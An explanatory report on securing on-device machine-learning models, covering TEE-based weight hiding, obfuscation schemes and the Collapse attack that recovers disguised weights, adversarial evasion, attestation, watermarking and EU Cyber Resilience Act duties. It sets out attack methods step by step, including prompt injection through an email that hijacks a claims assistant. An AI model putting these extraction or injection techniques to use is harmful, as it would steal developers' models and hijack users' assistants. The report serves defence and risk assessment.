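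TEESlice matched the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model and needed about a tenth as much computation in the TEE as earlier designs. The TEESlice paper describes the protection as equal to hiding the whole model, although stolen copies in its tests were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those made when the whole model was hidden. TEESlice also requires the developer to redesign and retrain the model, so it can't simply be added to an existing one.

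TensorShield divides the model more finely, choosing the individual blocks of weights that matter most to the model's decisions. According to Huang and colleagues, it protects the model almost as well as a full TEE and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier TEE designs. Choosing the blocks requires testing each model in advance, and measuring each type of hardware takes 23 to 90 minutes.

### Sending disguised weights to an untrusted chip

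Other designs let the graphics chip or NPU work with the private weights, but only in disguise. A layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. The TEE releases a disguised matrix W̃, the chip calculates XW̃, and the TEE applies a recovery step R for which:

R(XW̃) = XW

The recovery must take much less work than the original multiplication, or there is no point in using the chip. This rules out disguising the weights by adding a random number to each one. If N is the matrix of random numbers, the TEE has to subtract XN from the result, and calculating XN takes as much work as calculating XW.

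Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DynaMO, examined seven published designs in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* and found that all seven rely on one or more of four lighter-weight obfuscation methods.

| Disguise | What the chip receives | How the TEE recovers XW | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | W + S, where S is almost all zeros | Subtracts XS | Nearly all the weights |
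| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ, where A and B are very narrow | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | Everything outside a few directions |
| Permutation | W with its columns shuffled | Restores the order | Every column |
| Scaling | W with each column multiplied by a secret number | Divides by that number | The direction of every column |

Permutation and scaling can be combined. For example, suppose W has the columns (3, 4) and (4, 1), and the input is (1, 2). The correct outputs are 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 and 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The TEE doubles the first column to (6, 8), triples the second to (12, 3) and swaps them. The chip then calculates 1 × 12 + 2 × 3 = 18 and 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The TEE divides these by 3 and 2 to get 6 and 11, then swaps them to recover the correct outputs, and the chip never receives either original column.

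But (6, 8) points in the same direction as (3, 4), because scaling changes only a column's length. An attacker can compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two columns point the same way. Hong's team applied this measure to gradients.

Suppose the public model that the developer fine-tuned has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4.2, 0.9). The similarity of (6, 8) is 0.9996 with the first and 0.75 with the second, so the attacker knows it came from the first. The public column is about 4.98 long and the disguised one is 10 long, so the attacker multiplies (6, 8) by 0.498 and gets roughly (2.99, 3.99), close to the secret (3, 4). In a real layer, each column has hundreds of numbers and unrelated columns rarely point in similar directions, so the right match usually stands out even more clearly.

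### From ArrowMatch to Collapse

The ArrowMatch attack, published in 2025, matches directions in this way. Its designers also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a multiple of a secret vector v to every column. For example, adding v = (5, −9) to the column (6, 8) gives (11, −1). The result has a similarity of 0.55 with the correct public column and 0.95 with the wrong one, so ArrowMatch would pick the wrong column.

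The TEE can still undo the disguise with little computation. For the input (1, 2), the chip returns 11 − 2 = 9. The added vector contributed 5 − 18 = −13, so the TEE subtracts that and gets 22, as before. According to Huang and colleagues, ArrowCloak adds 46% overhead compared with offloading without a disguise.

In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with an attack called Collapse. Adding a multiple of a vector v to a column changes the column only in the direction of v, so its components perpendicular to v stay the same. In a layer whose columns contain 768 numbers, a mask of rank 2 changes each column in only two directions and leaves the other 766 exposed.

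The attacker doesn't know the secret directions at first, but can find them by comparing several disguised versions of the same weights. The TEE supplies these versions itself, because designs such as ArrowCloak regularly change their secret keys to stop anyone from studying one disguise for long. Collapse uses at least four versions and works in three stages:

1. It finds out which columns in different versions correspond. The attacker takes, say, 32 columns from each of two versions and calculates how many independent directions they contain. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the answer is 36, made up of 32 for the columns and 2 for each mask. If they share only 28 columns, it is 40. By swapping columns and repeating the calculation, the attacker can match them all.
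2. It compares the matched versions to find the directions that the masks use, and subtracts the masks.
3. It matches the remaining columns with the public model's, as ArrowMatch does, and estimates their lengths. It then fine-tunes the result on no more than 1% as much data as the developer used.

Designs without a low-rank mask don't require the first two stages. Changing the keys more often can make a design weaker because it gives the attacker more versions to compare.

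The researchers tested Collapse on four models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, using three text tasks and one image task. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies. For the middle column, the attacker fine-tuned the weights without removing their disguise.

| Protection | Disguised weights used directly (%) | After Collapse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter (sparse mask) | 39.6 | 90.5 |
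| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 41.1 | 90.6 |
| TSQP (scaling) | 40.5 | 90.5 |
| TransLinkGuard (permutation) | 41.0 | 90.6 |
| ArrowCloak (three disguises) | 41.0 | 90.3 |
| All four disguises | 39.7 | 90.0 |

An attacker with the undisguised weights reached 91.1% accuracy, and one with only the public model and the same small amount of data reached 62.5%. The disguised weights were therefore worse than the public model for an attacker who used them unchanged, but almost as good as the originals after Collapse. So low accuracy for an unauthorised user is poor evidence that a design protects the model.

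Zhou and colleagues applied each design's weight disguise to their own models and did not attack complete products. They tested only classification tasks, so the results don't show how well a stolen chatbot would write. They ran each test once, but the results are so consistent across designs that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The team also proposed a fix that mixes columns together. In the small example, the TEE might release 2 × (3, 4) + (4, 1) = (10, 9), which does not have the direction of either original column. The fix mixes rows in a similar way. It lowered the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%, about the same as for an attacker who ignored the disguised weights.

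However, the researchers tested the repair only against the existing version of Collapse, which assumes that columns keep their directions. They did not design an attack on the mixing, and they do not claim that the repair is secure in general. ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed to stop, but Collapse broke it a year later. The repair's results varied widely around the average. In one test, the copy was 31% more accurate than one made without the disguised weights, so those weights may still have given the attacker useful information.

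Offloading may not even save much time. In the team's prototype, one block of a small language model took about 900 milliseconds with the repair, of which only 5 were spent on the graphics chip. Most of the rest went on moving data between the TEE and the chip and recovering the results. The prototype runs Python in a computer's TEE, so a phone could be much faster. But because so little of the time was spent on the graphics chip, giving the TEE direct access to the NPU, as TZ-LLM does, may be the better approach.

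### Does secrecy make a model harder to fool?

Most of these experiments measure model theft, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need to steal a model to fool it. Suppose Google ran SafetyCore's image classifier entirely in a TEE. Nobody could extract and rebuild it with REOM, but anyone could still test pictures by sending them to their own phone and seeing which ones Google Messages blurred.

Attacks are harder without the exact gradient. In the REOM experiments, adversarial images computed on similar public models succeeded far less often than those computed on the rebuilt models. Hiding the weights could therefore stop many attackers who have only one attempt.

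An attacker who owns the phone can make thousands of attempts. In experiments by Hong's team, an attacker with their own surrogate model needed an average of 860 queries, which would take about 14 minutes at one picture a second. That attack relied on the model's confidence scores, which a TEE can withhold. Zhang and colleagues found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked showed only the final answer. Attacks that use only the final answer usually need many more queries, but they remain possible unless the TEE also limits how often it responds.

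If the TEE exposes part of the model, the attacker may not need many queries either. Zhang and colleagues also report that the rate at which adversarial examples computed on their stolen copies fooled the originals followed the same pattern as the copies' accuracy. Even TEESlice, which protects the private weights well, leaves the public model's weights exposed, and attackers use this kind of ancestor model to compute transferable examples.

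Direct measurements of evasion against a partly hidden model are rare. One set comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each holds a copy. *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) proposes using a TEE to stop a device's owner from computing adversarial examples on their copy and using them against everyone else.

Pelta hides only the first layers. Backpropagation multiplies the effects of every layer, so the attacker needs all of them to get the gradient. In the earlier example, the gradient is 0.14 × 0.30. If the TEE hides the 0.14, the attacker still knows the 0.30 but can't tell how much the input matters or in which direction to change it.

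Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, tested this on several image classifiers. The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 8, before and after hiding the first layers, on CIFAR-10 pictures that the model had originally classified correctly. APGD is an improved version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

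| Model | PGD (%) | APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2 → 99.2 | 0 → 90.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0 → 96.2 | 0 → 88.9 |
| ResNet-164 | 0 → 82.7 | 0 → 60.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 0 → 81.3 | 0 → 57.1 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0 → 74.1 | 0 → 57.3 |

For ViT-L/16, a large image model, the hidden part was 1.3% of the network and needed about 15 MB of secure memory. The researchers simulated the TEE by withholding information from the attacker, so they did not measure the effect on speed.

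Pelta's robust accuracy of 99.2% isn't comparable with the much lower figures for adversarial training, because all the attacks in the test rely on gradients and Pelta removes part of the gradient. Queyrut and colleagues state that it offers no defence against black-box attacks. They did not test adversarial examples computed on a separate model or a search that uses only queries, and a phone's owner could use either.

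The test also used a fairly weak attacker, which used a layer of random numbers to replace the missing part of the gradient. APGD still fooled ResNet-56 on 43% of the pictures. A better-prepared attacker could train a substitute for the hidden layers. The researchers argue that an attacker would have little time to do this because a federated model keeps changing, but a model on a phone may stay the same for months.

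Many app developers fine-tune only the last few layers of a public model, so the first layers stay identical to the public ones. An attacker can then download the weights that the TEE is hiding, possibly without training anything. Queyrut and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the hidden layers, but they acknowledge this possibility. They suggest that the developer train the first layers from scratch, which gives up some of the benefit of starting from a pre-trained model.

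They also tested a pair of models that took turns at random to classify pictures. When the attacker could see both models, an attack designed for the pair left the second model, a BiT, with a robust accuracy of 25%. When the TEE hid only the first model, the BiT's robust accuracy fell to 0.3%, because the attack then targeted only the BiT.

For language models, hiding the weights mainly makes it harder to compute optimised triggers like those of Neural Exec. This could substantially reduce the success of prompt injection if triggers computed on other models don't transfer. But an attacker can still write an instruction in plain words and put it in an email.

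## How can a vendor choose protections and repair models already shipped?

A protection is worth adding if it makes a likely attack much harder without spoiling the product for honest users. This depends on what the attacker wants, so a protection that helps one app may be useless in another.

### A nudity filter in a messaging app

Suppose a messaging app uses a model on the recipient's phone to blur explicit pictures before a teenager opens them. The attacker is a sender who installs the same app and tests altered pictures until one arrives unblurred. Hardly anyone wants to copy the model, since a competitor can train its own nudity detector.

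Robust training is the only protection that addresses the weakness itself, but it makes the model less accurate, and even a small error rate matters in a filter. Suppose the teenager receives 1,000 pictures, 5 of them explicit. A filter that wrongly blurs 1% of the harmless pictures raises about 10 false alarms. One that wrongly blurs 5% raises about 50, or ten for every explicit picture, and many users would turn it off. The vendor should therefore decide how many false alarms users will tolerate, then train for as much robustness as that limit allows.

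Recompressing and slightly resizing each picture before classifying it is a cheap extra, but it stops only attackers who haven't allowed for it.

Hiding the weights protects this app less, because the sender can still test pictures on their own phone. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would also be slow or need the phone maker's help. The vendor can get part of the benefit with little effort by returning only "blur" or "don't blur" to other apps and keeping the scores private.

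If the app encrypts messages end to end, the vendor can't see the pictures on its server, and moving the filter there would mean giving up that privacy. But the vendor can usually see how accounts behave, so it can limit how many messages a new account sends to strangers. This limit works no matter how well the sender has altered the picture. The vendor also shouldn't suspend anyone based only on the phone model's result, because an attacker can cause false alarms. If the vendor checks public uploads with a larger model, it should train the phone model separately, since a compressed copy of the larger model would help people attack the server.

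### A proprietary assistant

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an open 3-billion-parameter model on years of its claims correspondence to make an assistant that reads a customer's emails, drafts claims and submits them. A competitor could save a lot of work by copying the weights, and a stranger could hide instructions to the assistant in an email. The weights may also reveal something about the customers whose letters the insurer used for training.

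The insurer's most important decision is whether those weights need to be on the phone. It could use the phone's built-in model to summarise letters and run the fine-tuned model on a server, which would receive only the facts needed for the claim. Google recommends a similar split for apps that combine Gemini Nano with cloud models, and advises developers to keep sensitive system prompts (standing instructions for the model) on the server. The insurer would lose offline use and pay for each request. Someone could still try to imitate the model by collecting its answers, but the server could slow them down.

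If the assistant must work offline, encrypting the file is worth the small delay because it defeats automated scans. Stronger options are less attractive. TZ-LLM, which runs a whole language model in a TEE, needs changes that an app developer can't make. NNSplitter protects only 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, according to the survey by Huang and colleagues, but the Collapse attack recovered a model almost as accurate as the original. The insurer should probably ship only weights whose theft it could tolerate.

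The insurer should spend more on permissions than on filters to defend against hidden instructions. The survey recommends tracking where each piece of text came from, limiting the assistant to the tools it needs for the current task, and letting users confirm and reverse sensitive actions. The server should treat every request as though it came from a hijacked assistant. For example, it can check a claim against the policy and hold a change of bank account until the customer confirms it another way.

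### Can the server trust the phone?

Attestation gives a server evidence about the phone and app contacting it. On Android, an app can request a token from Google's Play Integrity service and send it to the developer's server. The token indicates whether Google recognises the app and whether the device passes Google's security checks. With Apple's App Attest, the phone creates a key in protected hardware, Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app, and the app signs its requests with that key. The server includes a fresh random value in its challenge so that nobody can reuse an old reply.

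This is useful for the insurer's assistant because the server can refuse requests from altered apps. Google offers Play Integrity to protect calls to its cloud models in the same way. But an offline nudity filter has no such server, and the phone's owner can remove a check that runs only inside the app.

Hobbyists have used attestation keys leaked from other devices to get some rooted phones past the stricter Play Integrity checks, which are meant to reject them. Google can revoke a leaked key only after finding it. Apple's App Attest does not separately report whether an iPhone is jailbroken, the equivalent of rooted. Stricter checks also shut out some honest users with old phones or alternative operating systems.

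Even perfect attestation would miss many of the relevant attacks. A thief can extract a model on a rooted phone, then contact the server from an unmodified phone. Attestation also wouldn't detect an attack delivered in a malicious email, because the app and phone that process the email are genuine and pass every check.

### What can the vendor log?

AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, keeps no record of inputs or outputs after processing them, according to Google. This protects users, but it also prevents Google from searching old requests for signs of an attack.

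A vendor can still collect the model's version, failed integrity checks, and unusual delays or power use without seeing any content. These records may reveal a replaced or damaged model, but not a successful bypass of the nudity filter, because the filter gives the altered picture a low score, as it would a harmless picture.

The recipient can notice the mistake, so the app could offer a button to report it. Sending the picture to the vendor would undo much of the privacy benefit, and could be illegal if it shows a child. The phone could instead recompress the picture, classify it again and report only how much the score changed. A large change would suggest tampering, since recompression usually has little effect on an ordinary picture's score.

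The vendor can also count mistakes without learning who reported them. Suppose each phone answers the question "Did the user correct the filter this week?" but gives the wrong answer 25% of the time, at random. The vendor can then estimate the true share of phones with corrections:

estimated share = (share answering yes − 0.25) / 0.5

If the true share is 1%, about 25.5% of phones answer yes. With a million phones, the random error in the estimate is typically about 0.09 percentage points, so the vendor would notice a widespread attack that raised the share from 1% to 1.5%. A targeted attack on 100 people would raise it by only 0.01 points, so the vendor would learn of it only if a victim reported the problem.

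### Getting a repair onto phones

Google can repair Gemini Nano through AICore without waiting for each app developer, but changing the list of packages allowed to connect to AICore requires a full Android update. Apple took 160 days to release its hardening against the Apple Intelligence attack and delivered it in a system update.

Google's description of AICore gives no deadline for a new model to reach every phone. A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that Chrome users can remove Gemini Nano, after which it "will no longer download or update". Chrome also uninstalls the model when the computer runs low on resources. Removal prevents attacks on the model but also disables the scam detection that depends on it.

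Old versions can remain in use for a long time. If a share n of phones never update and a share u of the others update each week, the share still exposed after t weeks is:

exposed share = n + (1 − n)(1 − u)ᵗ

With n = 5% and u = 20%, about 21% of phones still have the old model after eight weeks. These rates are invented, but the example shows why a release date is a poor measure of when users are safe. A vendor should publish how many active devices have the repaired model.

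An old model file's signature also remains valid, so unless the app enforces a minimum version, someone who can replace the file may be able to reinstall the faulty one. A server can refuse old versions, but an app that works offline can't rely on that check.

While a large update is still reaching devices, the vendor can send a small settings file that disables a feature or changes a threshold. For the toy detector used earlier, lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch some existing attack pictures that scored just below 0.5. But hiding a photo that scores 0.99 would then take a change of about 9 brightness levels instead of 8, so an attacker could soon adapt. An attacker could also adapt to a retrained model, so the vendor should repeat the whole attack against it.

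### Proving that someone stole the model

A watermark is a secret response built into a model so that its owner can recognise a copy. The owner sends the suspect app pictures containing a secret pattern and checks whether the app returns the chosen wrong label. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it would be pointless for the nudity filter, but it could help a developer whose weights are valuable.

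THEMIS, the watermarking tool mentioned earlier, is meant for app stores, which could mark models for developers who lack the expertise. It rebuilds the model in a form that allows changes and then edits its final layer. For pictures with the secret pattern, it records the layer's inputs X and the scores for each label. It then swaps the score of the correct label with that of the secret one. If a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "go straight", the new targets are 2 and 9. THEMIS calculates new weights in one step:

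W′ = X⁺(T′ − b)

T′ contains the swapped scores and b is the layer's existing offset. X⁺, the pseudo-inverse of X, gives the weights that best fit the new scores. The whole process requires no training and took between 49 seconds and five minutes in five real apps.

The table shows how THEMIS performed on three common networks, each trained on four image datasets.

| Data available for marking | Marked pictures given the secret label (%) | Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures (points) |
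|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data like the model's own | 93–99 | 0.1–0.9 |
| A tenth as much | 87–95 | 1.9–6.7 |
| None, so the tool makes its own | 80–90 | 3.5–12.8 |

A developer who has the training data should add the mark before release, because an app store that adds it without that data could make a medical app noticeably worse.

Of the 403 Google Play apps in the larger test, Huang and colleagues counted 327 as successes because they still ran and responded to the secret pattern. The failures came from protection against repackaging and from unfamiliar decryption code. The tool also extracted 90% of the apps' 21 encrypted models, compared with 33% for the older tool by Sun's team, so it could also help thieves.

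To claim ownership, the researchers require a model to give the secret label to at least 40% of marked pictures, a threshold they chose after testing 100 marked and 100 clean models. If a clean model gave the secret label 10% of the time, independently for each picture, the chance of reaching 40 out of 100 would be less than one in a hundred trillion. But the pictures all contain the same pattern, so the answers aren't independent and the true chance could be higher.

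A thief can defeat the watermark without finding it. According to the survey, converting the model to another framework, encrypting it, or wrapping it in code that changes its inputs and outputs can disrupt the secret response. Suppose the watermark makes a skin app label a melanoma as a vascular lesion. If the thief's app displays only "see a doctor" for both, the owner's test can't detect the watermark. Cropping or blurring the corner that contains the pattern may also work. The thief only has to push the response below 40%, though an owner with more test pictures could argue for a lower threshold.

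The THEMIS paper tests robustness against thieves who train a new model on the stolen model's outputs. It leaves out fine-tuning and pruning because on-device models don't support training. That reasoning is weak, since REOM had already converted most readable LiteRT models into trainable ones.

This kind of watermark is also a backdoor. In the paper's tests, the model classified marked stop signs as "go straight" or "keep left". Anyone who learned the secret pattern could use it against drivers, so a vendor should choose a pair of labels that would be harmless to confuse. A vendor should also keep dated copies of the weights and training records, since the Beijing court in the Douyin case inferred copying without a watermark.

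### What the rules require

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *AI 100-2*, a voluntary guide that sets out shared terms for attacks on machine learning and the known defences. It classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has a voluntary standard for mobile apps. Under version 2, apps should enforce updates and, where the threat justifies it, check the platform's integrity and resist tampering and analysis. The standard treats this resistance as an extra layer of protection and includes no control for adversarial examples.

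The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Its duties take effect in stages.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities: a warning within 24 hours, details within 72, and a final report within 14 days of a fix | 11 September 2026 |
| Report severe security incidents: the same first two deadlines, then a final report within a month of the second notice | 11 September 2026 |
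| Assess risks and sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| Handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | 11 December 2027 |
| Keep each security update available for at least ten years, or until support ends if later | 11 December 2027 |

Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from the later duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty already covers them. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, this duty continues after support ends, although manufacturers don't have to search old products for problems. Manufacturers that breach the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

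Security updates must install automatically by default where appropriate, and users must be able to opt out. Manufacturers must also separate security updates from feature updates where technically feasible. This separation is hard for a model because retraining it to resist an attack can also change its answers to ordinary inputs.

A vendor may repair only the newest version of its software if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their hardware. A company whose new model runs only on new phones probably couldn't use this exception. The Act also requires products to record relevant security activity, again with an opt-out, and to process no more data than necessary. Neither requirement obliges products to send a user's photos or prompts to the vendor.

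The Act excludes products covered by EU rules on medical devices and vehicle approval. A traffic-sign recogniser built into a car, or a skin cancer app that counts as a medical device, therefore falls under other laws.

### Is a fooled model a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that an attacker can reliably fool seems to fit that definition. The Act's introductory text lists adversarial attacks among "AI specific vulnerabilities", but only when discussing AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, which probably don't include a nudity filter.

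Nearly every image classifier has this weakness, but the Act avoids banning them all by basing its requirements on a risk assessment and by treating a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A sticker attack that works only in a laboratory would probably not count as exploitable. The SafetyCore attack is more likely to count, because the altered pictures triggered false alarms in the real app.

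The reporting duty is narrower because it requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Good-faith research doesn't count, so the SafetyCore paper alone wouldn't have triggered the duty. A criminal who used a hidden instruction to make the insurer's assistant submit a false claim probably would trigger it. The case of a teenager who fools an age check on their own phone is harder to classify, because the phone's owner has given permission, even if the online service hasn't. The same problem arises when a competitor copies a model from a phone it bought.

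The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Under the guidance, the 24-hour reporting period begins when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). A vendor whose filter keeps no record of its inputs may rarely become that certain unless a victim complains.
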